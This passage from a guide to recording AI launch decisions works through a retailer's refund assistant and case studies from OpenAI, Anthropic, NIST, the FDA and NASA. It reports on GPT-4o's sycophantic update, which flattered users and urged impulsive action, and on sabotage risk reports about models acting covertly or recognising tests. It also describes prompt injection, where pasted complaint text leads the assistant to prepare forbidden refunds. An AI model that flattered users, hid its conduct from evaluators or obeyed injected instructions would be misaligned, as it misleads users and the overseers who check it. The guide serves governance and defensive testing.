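| Question | EU Measure 7.2 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim or request | Partly: that the risks are acceptable | Yes: a proposed deployment |
| 2. Why unsettled | No | Partly: limitations in the information |
| 3. Material | Not here, though the developer also reports its risk assessment to the AI Office | Yes: the two reports |
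| 4. Decider | Partly: how the developer decided | Partly: the advisory group's decision, but not the chief executive's |
| 5. Rule and application | Yes: the justification, with safety margins | Partly: defined thresholds for capabilities, but not for safeguards |
| 6. Status, place and duration | Partly: no end date | Partly: no end date |
| 7. What it does not establish | No | No |
| 8. What must stay true | Yes: the foreseeable conditions | Partly: significant changes require new reports |
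| 9. Re-deriving it | No | No |
| 10. Challenge | No | Partly: employees can report suspected breaches |

OpenAI's largest gap is in the rule. The thresholds for capabilities are fairly concrete, but the test for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework gives no figure or level of confidence for that. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, and concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". That may be too harsh, since a company can hardly fix one number in advance for every kind of safeguard. But the record of an individual launch then has to supply the missing assurance. If the advisory group was confident, it should write down why, perhaps including how many hours outside testers spent trying to get past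 the safeguards and how often they succeeded.

Neither format has a place to state what an approval does not establish. A developer using either one would need only a few minutes to add that statement, an end date and a way to challenge the decision.

The rule can also change while a product is being prepared for launch. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it had decided that it needed more. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Yet when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

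Under that version, if a model is rated Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, tightened its security requirements, and in September announced stronger safeguards for the model's release. GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, launched in November. Anyone judging that launch would need to know what OpenAI had adopted as its Critical standard by then, and when. Entering "Preparedness Framework, April 2025" in the rule field would be accurate, but it would leave out both the standard and its adoption date.

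### Who writes the record, at what length and when

The team that wants the launch knows the most about the system, so it can fill in the question, the options and the evidence before the meeting. It should not write the grounds, because a product team will tend to record the argument it made, which may not be the one that persuaded the decider. Joan Pritchard may have accepted staff approval because of the error rate, while the product manager believes the reason was the weekend queues. The chair or a secretary can draft the remaining fields during the meeting and read them aloud before anyone leaves, and the decider then corrects and signs them. Reading aloud is tedious, but it helps people notice vague phrases like "sensible limits".

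If a language model drafts the record from a transcript, the decider has to check the grounds with particular care, because the model can produce a plausible reason that nobody in the discussion relied on.

The retailer's eight usable entries and four extra lines fit on one or two pages, and most launches need no more. Under the EU code, documentation should be detailed in proportion to the risk, and developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards and need few new ones. A record can likewise cite an earlier record and explain why it still applies.

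Every record should have the same fields, but higher-stakes decisions need more evidence and reasoning. Letting the assistant answer questions about opening hours might take one line per field. A frontier model may need hundreds of pages of test reports, but the decision still fits on two pages that cite them, and a reader can start there. Small records should keep every field, because the retailer's trouble began with a small pilot whose scope nobody wrote down.

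The record has to exist when the decision takes effect, partly because material disappears. According to the EU code, information leading up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident, so developers need to keep track of it beforehand. The retailer's refund log would not help if the supplier deleted the version history each quarter.

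The other reason concerns the grounds, and Brandes takes it from administrative law. American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court restated in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not provide new ones. Organisations can adopt the same rule for launches. If someone asks in December what "current model" meant, Pritchard can add a dated note to the October record. If she has since found a better reason for keeping automatic refunds off, she should record it in a new decision with its own date and evidence.

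OpenAI's announcement of 7 August says it reached its conclusion about Astra the previous night, while its post of 18 August dates the conclusion to 7 August. The discrepancy seems to have made no practical difference. But a company that requires extra monitoring from the moment it reaches such a conclusion needs to record a single time for it, or nobody can later establish whether work done that night broke the rule.

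## Writing conditions that can be checked

A condition is something that somebody must do, or that must stay true, for an approval to hold. It is useful only if a stranger can find out whether it was met. In the retailer's October record, the assistant may prepare refunds, provided that a member of staff approves each one. If that condition is recorded only as "staff to approve refunds", somebody who asks in January whether the shop met it will get an answer that depends on whom they ask.

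### Four kinds of condition

A team must finish some work before launch, such as proving that the payment system refuses a refund without staff approval. Limits, such as the £50 ceiling, apply for as long as the system runs. Other work is due after launch, either because it needs real users or because the business will not wait for it. An expiry date ends the permission unless somebody renews it. If an organisation mixes these in one list, a reader can't tell which items should have stopped the launch.

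Every condition needs an owner, a test, evidence of the result, a deadline, and a consequence if the owner misses it. The retailer's might look like this.

| Kind | Condition and test | Owner | Evidence | Date | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The payment system rejects 50 out of 50 trial refunds that lack staff approval | David Marsh, operations | Log of the 50 attempts | Before 15 October | Refunds stay off |
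| Limit throughout | No refund goes out above £50 or without the name of the person who approved it | David Marsh | List of the week's refunds, with names | Every Monday | Refunds stop the same day |
| After launch | The assistant prepares no forbidden refund in 200 test complaints that contain pasted instructions | Gill Foster, security | Test log, with model version | 15 November | Staff prepare refunds by hand from 16 November |
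| Expiry | The permission ends unless the head of customer service renews it in writing | Joan Pritchard | Signed renewal | 31 January | The assistant loses access to the refund tool |

The last column is the hardest to agree on because the team has to say in advance what it will give up. In every row, the assistant loses something unless somebody produces the evidence. Without that default, stopping would depend on someone having the courage to switch off a working service. If certain conditions are not met, the team should also make a new decision about the whole launch.

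### Rewriting "monitor for misuse"

Suppose the October group had added "monitor for misuse". Everyone could have agreed to it, because nobody could fail it. A manager who glanced at a few chats in November would have complied. A checkable version is longer:

> Every Monday, Gill Foster reads 100 conversations picked at random from the previous week. She counts those in which a customer tried to get money with pasted instructions or a false order number, and files the count with the conversation numbers by noon. If she counts two or more, or files nothing, the assistant stops preparing refunds until Joan Pritchard decides otherwise.

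Because the condition includes numbers, readers can also work out how likely it is to catch misuse. If one conversation in 20 involves misuse, a random sample of 100 will contain two or more cases about 96% of the time. If the rate is one in 100, the chance of finding two or more cases falls to about 26% in any given week, or about 71% at least once in four weeks. Stopping at a single case instead of two would raise the weekly chance to 63%, but would also cause more stoppages. These figures assume that Foster recognises misuse when she reads it.

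### Known weaknesses in US government systems

US federal agencies let computer systems run with known security weaknesses, on written terms. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the procedure. A senior manager, called the authorising official, must approve a system before it operates.

Assessors first test the system's security and privacy controls and report the deficiencies. The system's owner may fix some of them at once, and the assessors then test those controls again. They add the new results to the report but leave the original findings in place. The owner can attach a rebuttal, which doesn't alter the findings either. Weaknesses that still need work go into a plan of action and milestones. The plan lists each task, the resources it needs, its milestones and completion dates, and whether the task should be done before or after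 authorisation.

The authorising official reads the plan with the rest of the package and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only this official can accept the risk, and they cannot delegate the decision. An approval comes with terms and conditions, which the owner has to acknowledge, and the official keeps checking that the owner follows them. The approval also has an end date, unless the agency monitors the system well enough to rely on regular reviews instead.

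CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has its staff work out whether money is available before they set a completion date, and it treats verifying a fix as a separate step from making one. A launch review could easily adopt both practices. A due date is only a guess if the work has no budget, and the person who made a fix is badly placed to judge whether it worked.

A weakness that the official accepts stays in the assessment report but needs no entry in the plan. A short plan may therefore mean that the owner fixed nearly everything, or that the official accepted nearly everything. Anyone who judges a system by its plan needs to know how many weaknesses the owner fixed and how many the official accepted.

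### What became of the FDA's conditions

There are public figures on how such promises turn out for drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medicine and have the company study it further while it is on sale. A postmarketing requirement is a study that the company must do under a law or regulation, for instance to investigate a serious risk, test the medicine in children, or verify a benefit that was only predicted when the FDA granted accelerated approval. A postmarketing commitment is a study that the company agrees to in writing but is not legally required to do.

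Each study should have a schedule with dates for the protocol, completion and final report, and the company reports its progress every year. A study counts as fulfilled only when the FDA confirms this in writing. Except for some paediatric studies, the FDA measures lateness against the original schedule, even where it has since acknowledged that the company needs more time.

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives the status of studies as of 30 September 2024. The table covers the studies that the FDA set up in its 2018 financial year, at least six years earlier.

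| Status | Meaning | 316 requirements | 100 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The FDA has confirmed that the company met it | 112 (35%) | 69 |
| Released | The FDA has dropped it as no longer feasible or useful, or because the company withdrew the drug's application | 64 (20%) | 13 |
| Submitted | The FDA has the final report | 19 (6%) | 6 |
| Ongoing | On or ahead of the original schedule | 33 (10%) | 2 |
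| Pending | Not started, and not yet due to start | 13 (4%) | 0 |
| Delayed | Behind the original schedule | 75 (24%) | 10 |

"Released" is the nearest category to "never done", but it slightly overstates how many requirements were dropped. The FDA released 81 requirements in its 2024 financial year and replaced 19 of them with revised ones.

Across all years, 489 of 1,636 open requirements (30%) were off schedule, as were 79 of 386 open commitments (20%). The figure for requirements understates how often companies fall behind, because it includes 616 studies that had not reached their start date. Without those, 48% were off schedule. That figure overstates the problem, because finished studies leave the count and late ones stay in it, so the 2018 group is the fairer guide. The FDA did not receive 101 of 750 yearly status reports in the year they were due.

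Companies did much better on studies that the law didn't require. This is probably because the studies differ in difficulty, though the figures are not enough to confirm this. Among open requirements, 41% of paediatric ones were off schedule, compared with 25% of those about safety risks and 17% of those attached to accelerated approvals. Companies have to report on the accelerated-approval requirements about every six months, which may help keep them on schedule.

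Even a legally binding condition is hard to enforce if it has no date. Under the FDA's definitions, a study that hasn't started becomes "delayed" only when its start date passes, so a study without a start date could stay "pending" indefinitely. In 2007 Congress told the agency to review its backlog of open studies every year and, by the FDA's account, to assign them start dates and estimated completion dates. According to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, 63% of that backlog was initially classed as pending and 7% as delayed.

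The lesson for a launch review is that work due after approval often arrives late, even with a regulator, a legal duty and public reporting. A trial may be late because it struggles to recruit patients, not because anyone was negligent. AI launches also have shorter timescales than medicines. A test due in a year may cover a model that the supplier has already withdrawn by then, so the due date should fall well within the version's expected life.

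### Anthropic's promise of sabotage reports

Anthropic made a post-launch promise that outsiders could track across its documents. Its policy at the time set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had to argue that any model past this threshold would not pose an unacceptable risk by pursuing goals its developers never intended. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already made one such argument as practice.

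By the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the threshold had become hard to apply. The model had just reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could rule out that it had crossed the threshold, so the company also relied on a survey of 18 staff who used the model heavily. None thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. In the system card, Anthropic then promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities, whether or not they crossed the threshold. This condition is easier to check because it depends on whether a model is clearly better than a particular earlier model, rather than whether it can do a researcher's job.

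Opus 4.6 followed in early February 2026. In its system card, Anthropic restated the promise and said it had prepared a report that would appear shortly after launch. On 10 February it added a dated link to the report. The same day, Anthropic (2026) logged the publication on its policy page and named the commitment the report fulfilled. The *Sabotage Risk Report* opens with a quotation from the Opus 4.6 system card and rates the risk "very low but not negligible". A reader who finds any one of these documents can use it to find the others.

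METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, also reviewed the report's versions of 11 February and 3 March. It directed readers to its review of the February version, which was the report as METR first received it.

The promise would still do badly in the retailer's table because, although it had a public standard and produced public evidence, it named no owner, due date or consequence. Without a due date, Anthropic could keep the promise even if customers used the model before outsiders had read the argument for its safety. The promise also didn't define "clearly". The Opus 4.6 system card omitted the word when restating the promise, which would have widened it to any more capable frontier model, and the policy log restored it. Readers could spot the difference because the original was still online.

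Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the duty to report on each model with periodic Risk Reports, plus a discussion whenever Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports. The first Risk Report, published in February, covered the same eight routes to sabotage as the Opus 4.6 report, so the substance carried over. An organisation that merges an old condition into a new scheme should add a line that names the condition and states whether it still applies as written.

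Exact dates let readers see even small misses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ran out. It explained that the delay had produced better tests, then clarified the interval and extended it to six months. The extension may well have been sensible, but a later reader needs both intervals to see that the company allowed itself more time after missing a deadline.

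### Exemptions, pilots and missing owners

An exemption can last much longer than intended. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons requests in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

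Anthropic later searched the conversations using a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that did not, plus a random 30 from the safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company nevertheless revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". A standing limit of "the filters run on all traffic" would not have been enough by itself to reveal the gap. The evidence also needed to include a regular count of conversations on each platform, with and without filters, from a source that the setting could not switch off. The exemption needed its own owner and expiry date.

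Pilots last for a similar reason. Customers start to rely on the pilot and each extension looks smaller than a launch, so the pilot becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The retailer can set an end date and also limit renewals, for example by requiring a full launch review for a second extension request.

Some forms make it easy to leave out the owner. *Internal review and next steps*, part of a form for assessing AI uses from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, has a risk table with columns for the risk, its treatments and the risk that remains. The same page asks for the legal adviser's name, position and date, but the table has no column for who will carry out a treatment, by when, or how anyone will know it was done, so an agency could complete it properly without making anyone responsible for the treatments.

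### Delaying a launch or approving it with conditions

Before launch, the product team wants the decider's approval, so it has a strong reason to finish the work. After launch, users would notice if the system were withdrawn, and the team has usually moved on to the next release. This is the main argument for delaying launch, and the FDA's figures are consistent with it, though they come from a very different kind of work.

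Delay also leaves customers waiting in the weekend queues. It can hold back the evidence itself when only real use will produce it, which is why Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to a limited group first. Anthropic also argues in its policy that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, records an initially negative reaction, mainly because the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. It also notes that the company was not lowering any existing safeguard.

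For an ordinary launch, the approver can decide condition by condition what must be done before launch. Work belongs before launch if it guards against harm that nobody can undo, or if the team can do it without users. Foster's test of pasted instructions needs no customers, so it would normally come before launch. Pritchard can allow it a month after launch only because staff approve every refund in the meantime. If the assistant paid refunds by itself, the launch would have to wait for the test.

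The number of conditions also matters. If a launch depends on six pieces of later work, each with an independent 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all six do is about 12%. A decider who would not be comfortable with the system while one or two of them are late should delay the launch or approve something smaller. If no condition would reduce the risk enough, somebody with the authority has to accept the remaining risk or refuse the launch.

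## Recording unresolved risks and disagreement

When Joan Pritchard let the retailer's assistant prepare refunds starting on 15 October, nobody had tested whether a customer could trick it with pasted instructions. She noted this in one line, under evidence. Someone reading that line in December will learn that a test was missing, but not what could go wrong, who would be harmed, or whether Pritchard had knowingly accepted the risk.

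### The parts of a risk entry

A risk is unresolved if, when someone approves a launch, the possible harm remains despite safeguards or its size is unknown. Gill Foster, who handles security, could record one as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path to harm | A customer pastes text into a complaint that reads like an order from the shop. The assistant obeys and prepares a refund that the terms forbid. A member of staff approves it, and the shop pays. |
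| Who bears it | The shop loses up to £50 each time. If the fraudster used a stranger's order number, the shop may later refuse that customer a genuine refund. |
| Estimate and uncertainty | We do not know how often the assistant would obey. With a cap of 300 refunds a week, the shop cannot lose more than £15,000 a week. |
| Safeguards and their limits | Staff approve every refund, but they see the assistant's summary, not the complaint itself. |
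| Not tested | Pasted instructions; false order numbers. |
| Accepted by | Joan Pritchard, head of customer service, until 15 November. |
| What would settle it | Foster's 200 test complaints, due on 15 November. |

Writing out the path step by step shows where somebody could interrupt it. Staff who see only a summary will not notice the pasted text, and showing them the original complaint would take almost no effort. Pritchard added the cap because Foster found that she couldn't put an upper limit on the loss when nothing limited the number of refunds.

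The entry should make clear whether a figure is an estimate or only an upper limit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level that matters for a threshold in its safety policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only "less than two" cannot tell whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

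NIST's AI risk framework has separate provisions for deciding whether to proceed (MANAGE 1.1) and for documenting leftover risks, defined as the sum of all unmitigated risks (MANAGE 1.4). A team could approve a launch and file its list of leftover risks without the decision-maker reading it. The launch decision record should therefore show which risks the decision-maker knew about and accepted.

The word "sum" in NIST's definition is useful, even though harms as different as a lost refund and a leaked address can't be added together. Ten independent risks that each have a 3% chance of causing harm during a pilot give a 26% chance that at least one will, which a decider who approves them one at a time may not notice. MANAGE 1.4 also names only acquirers and end users, but other people can be harmed, such as someone whose order number is used by a fraudster and who may never have used the assistant.

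### Small risks and unmeasured ones

Many risk registers use "low" both for risks that somebody measured and found small and for risks that nobody could measure but that seemed unlikely. A later reader should check that nothing has changed since the measured risks were assessed, while the unmeasured ones still need to be measured.

Suppose Foster runs her 200 test complaints and the assistant resists every one. An assistant that obeyed 1.5% of such complaints would have only about a 5% chance of resisting all 200, so the true rate is probably lower than that. If she ran only 20, a clean result would be equally strong evidence only against rates above about 14%. If she ran none, she would have no test evidence about the rate. All three cases could appear in a register as "no known failures". Even the full test covers only the tricks that Foster thought of, and fraudsters will try others.

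Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Someone who reads only the summary can see that the second rating depends more on judgement.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment risk rating to "low" in August as a response to greater uncertainty, although the company's argument still pointed to "very low". That is a cautious choice, but a rating that combines the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate can rise because the risk grew or because confidence fell. A record should give the two separately, for instance as "probably very low; confidence moderate, down from February".

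It also helps to name the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong. The limitations section of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four such assumptions and notes, for example, that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes and might recognise tests more often. thezvi points out that Anthropic concedes several of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert abilities did. A reviewer with a day to spare should therefore use it to check that claim.

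### Who may accept a risk

Risk acceptance is a named person's decision, within their authority, to proceed despite an unresolved risk. Organisations often tie that authority to the size of the risk. Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's form for assessing AI uses, an agency's governance body may accept a medium risk, recommend treatments, or refuse the risk and recommend against proceeding. If a high risk remains after that review, the agency considers whether to bring in outside reviewers. It must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, but the form doesn't specify who makes that decision.

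This kind of scheme assigns risks by size, so it can't assign one that nobody has measured. The safest rule is to assume that such a risk is as large as the evidence allows. For the pasted instructions, that is £15,000 a week, and if Pritchard isn't allowed to risk that much of the shop's money, her manager should decide.

Someone with authority to risk the shop's money also does not obviously have authority to risk other people's losses. If a fraudster uses a customer's order number, that customer has not agreed to the risk, and nobody could have identified them in advance to ask. The shop can cover this loss by promising to pay any genuine refund that a fraudster has already claimed. Where no such promise is possible, as with physical injury, the entry should state that the person who accepted the risk does not bear it.

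### Writing down an objection

Foster agrees with the risk entry but thinks Pritchard should not have approved the pilot. Minutes might reduce this to "security raised some concerns about staff approval", which anyone could dismiss. A usable record of dissent has four parts.

Foster objects that staff will approve whatever the assistant puts in front of them. She says that by December they will have seen a couple of thousand refunds, nearly all correct, and will have stopped reading, even though their approval is the only safeguard against paying out on a forged complaint. Marsh, from operations, replies that approvers have to look up each order before they can release the payment, and that the approvers will rotate weekly. Foster agrees that Marsh has understood the objection but does not accept the reply, because people can look up an order without thinking about it. To test this, Foster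 will slip 40 forbidden refunds into the queue in November, with payment blocked. She expects staff to approve ten or more, and Marsh expects two or fewer. Any number in between will leave the question open.

The objector should write the objection, because the person who has to answer it will tend to write one that is easier to answer. The third part records whether Foster thinks Marsh has understood her separately from whether she accepts his answer. She confirms that he has understood her but still rejects his answer, so nobody can later claim that the meeting resolved her concern.

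The record has to include both predictions before the result is known. If a forged refund gets through in December, Foster will feel vindicated, and Marsh will reply that one mistake in thousands proves nothing. By naming numbers, they have agreed on what would count as evidence. If staff would approve a quarter of the forbidden refunds, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that they would approve two or fewer out of 40, so Marsh is very unlikely to win by luck.

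The record should also show whether an objection is to the decision or to its grounds. In May 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February report that covers automated research, a risk Anthropic rated very low. METR criticised the rigour of the argument and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. A reviewer can think this and still believe the risk is low. Better evidence would answer an objection to the grounds, but somebody who thinks the risk is high wants a different decision.

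### NASA's formal dissent

Most disagreements don't need four parts. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* lists three choices a team member has about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and file a dissent. The agency warns staff that filing is "a big deal". NASA (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests, and important enough for higher management to review promptly.

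Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the two sides then write a memo together. It covers the issue, the facts both sides agree on, each position with its reasons and likely effects, and their recommendations. A representative of each view approves the text, the other affected parties concur, and the memo goes to the next level of management. If time is short, the parties can present the same material in person. The dissenter can take the matter through successive levels of management, up to the head of the agency.

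The joint memo is the part most worth copying. Writing it would require Foster and Marsh to start with what they agree on, for example that approvers see only a summary. They might find that this explains most of their disagreement, and that showing staff the full complaint would satisfy them both.

NASA also makes its technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health, responsible for seeing each dissent through to a resolution. In a small company, a finance director with no stake in the launch might fill this role. According to a NASA memo, management rejected a team's proposal to let each centre settle dissents itself, because people would have lost the right to appeal to a higher level. By the same reasoning, Foster's appeal should probably go to somebody other than Pritchard, who made the decision.

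NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges past mishaps and tragedies in which people had technically sound views that decision-makers never heard. But a dissent procedure can't make people feel safe using it. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) quotes NASA's promise of open discussion "with no suppression or retribution". In July 2025, *Flying* reported that more than 280 current and former NASA employees had sent the agency's interim head a formal dissent against "rapid and wasteful changes", in which they complained that fear was silencing staff.

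### Named and unnamed objections

A named objection is more useful than an anonymous one because the decider can ask the objector what they meant and judge how much they know about the subject. The objector can also check the reply, and a reviewer can go back to them a year later. NASA's joint memo can hardly work without names, because someone has to approve the wording for each side.

Anonymity protects people who fear for their jobs, but less than it seems to. If Foster is the only person at the retailer who understands pasted instructions, leaving the name out of the record won't hide who objected. One compromise is to record the objector's area of expertise and give the name only to someone outside the product team, who can relay questions to and from the objector.

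Companies often set up anonymous channels only for reports of possible rule breaches. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously or by name, offers more than one recipient, and promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the complaint is about that officer, a board member must also receive it. An employee who thinks a launch follows the rules but is still a mistake has no breach to report, and has to rely on the internal feedback that goes with each Risk Report to the chief executive and the board.

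### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A concern may also be too vague for any of these forms. The best-documented objection to an AI launch, for example, had no supporting data. NASA renamed its "dissenting opinions" as "formal dissent" in 2020 because "opinion" suggested that a dissent could rest on something other than data.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

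OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

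Before launch, the automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some worried about its tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it, and none of the deployment tests tracked it.

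OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unfavorable impressions, and it launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, early use had revealed a problem. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed its launch process. Behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small ones.

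Recording that "some testers felt it was slightly off" would probably not have changed the decision by itself. The people who decided already knew about the concern and gave it less weight than the numbers.

The questions in a dissent entry might have helped more. If the testers had been asked for the strongest form of their objection, one of them might have said that the model agreed too readily. If somebody had then asked what evidence would settle the disagreement, OpenAI would have found that it had no test for excessive agreement, so its good results didn't show whether the testers were right. The A/B test helped little because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the model had been trained partly on users' approval. OpenAI could then have held the update until it had written a test, or released it to fewer people with instructions to look for flattery.

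Or the testers might have answered that they couldn't explain it any better. Since OpenAI reversed the update within days, even a perfect record could have spared users only a short exposure. The company also reviewed the testers' remarks after it knew the outcome, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that hindsight can make a faint doubt look like a warning. OpenAI's account doesn't show how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well.

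Records kept over many launches could show whether testers' vague remarks predict trouble. Suppose testers had called 10 of 40 updates "slightly off", and 4 of those 10 later caused trouble, compared with 2 of the other 30. The rate of trouble would be 40% for updates with the remark and 7% for those without it, which would give whoever decides on the next "slightly off" update a good reason to delay it.

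### Risks that rivals already pose

Developers of advanced models sometimes justify accepting a risk by arguing that a launch adds little to it if a would-be attacker can already get the same help from another company's model. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Absolute risk is the harm that could follow from the model, whereas marginal risk is how much the launch adds to that harm, given what competitors do anyway.

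Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and the company still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It applies extra requirements if Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds. The Risk Report must then also cover how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the assessment, what benefits the company expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

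GovAI describes this approval as necessary whenever a decision is partly based on marginal risk, but the policy requires it only when the marginal-risk argument plays a "major" role. Anthropic does not define "major" or specify who judges it. Whoever decides could ask whether the answer would be the same if no competitor existed. If not, the argument has played a major role. In February the company didn't need the argument, because it rated each of its priority risks as low in absolute terms.

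In the argument's favor, refusing to launch may not prevent any harm. A developer that stops alone also loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. GovAI's commentators largely agree that the problem is real.

The strength of the argument depends on whether rivals' models are substitutes. Suppose five developers have similar models. If one attacker would use whichever is available and has a 2% chance of success, withdrawing a single model changes nothing. But if each developer separately runs a 2% risk that its own model sabotages something or is stolen, the chance of at least one such incident is 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one developer stops. Each company is responsible for nearly a fifth of the total and can still describe its share as small. A developer should therefore make the argument separately for each risk. It may hold for weapons advice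 that is freely available elsewhere, but it is weak for accidents inside the company.

Competitors also respond to each other. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that it may speed up other developers, who can copy its models' outputs, learn from its methods or attract investment by following its success. A launch that looks marginal today may therefore help create the competition used to justify the next one. Companies also have an incentive to play down this effect. GovAI warns that a pause commitment with an exception for competition would have encouraged Anthropic to call a marginal increase small even when it wasn't.

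Developers have more power to slow down than the argument can suggest. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a sequel to a September call for slower AI development. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It shows that one developer was willing to accept a short delay, though not that it could sustain a long one.

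Anyone who bases a launch decision on marginal risk should record the absolute estimate first, then the marginal one, with the names of the rival models and the date of the comparison. The comparison is of little use to the retailer, because its customers lose the same amount when its assistant makes a mistake, however bad other retailers' assistants are.

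## Deciding when a settled question is reopened

In December, the retailer's product manager proposes letting the assistant pay refunds of up to £50 without staff approval. Two of the reviewers joined the company in November, so the idea is new to them. By reading the October record, they can find out in about ten minutes whether there is anything to discuss.

### Five steps for a later review

1. Find the latest record that decides the question, and any notes that amend it.
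2. Compare its scope with the system as it runs now, or as the team wants to run it.
3. Check whether the conditions have held and whether any reopening trigger has occurred.
4. Ask what is new, meaning a fact that the earlier group lacked or a mistake in its reasoning.
5. Let the decision stand, amend part of it or supersede it, and write down which and why.

The order matters, because people who start by asking whether a proposal is a good idea are already having the debate.

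The October group rejected automatic refunds up to £50 because the model made one error in 89, and the limit was one in 200. The shop still uses the same model, version 4.1, so that reasoning still applies, and the conditions have held. When the chair asks what is new, the product manager mentions the weekend queues, which the October group had already considered. The decision stands, and the chair adds a dated line to the record so that anyone who suggests the idea again can see it was reviewed in December.

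Suppose instead that the supplier had replaced version 4.1 the week before. The October approval would no longer cover the assistant, and staff would have to prepare refunds by hand until somebody approved the new version. The reason for rejecting automatic refunds would no longer apply either, because an error rate measured on one version is poor evidence about the next, so the product manager would be right to ask for a new test.

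Reviewers amend a record when they change one part of it and the reasons for the rest still hold. Lowering the ceiling from £50 to £30 would be an amendment, and a dated note would be enough. If the reasons no longer hold, reviewers supersede the record by writing a new one and keeping the old one readable. The two records have to link to each other, and the old one has to show its new status at the top, because people searching for a decision often find the old version first. Editing the old text in place would be quicker, but it would hide what the October group knew.

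### Writing a reopening trigger

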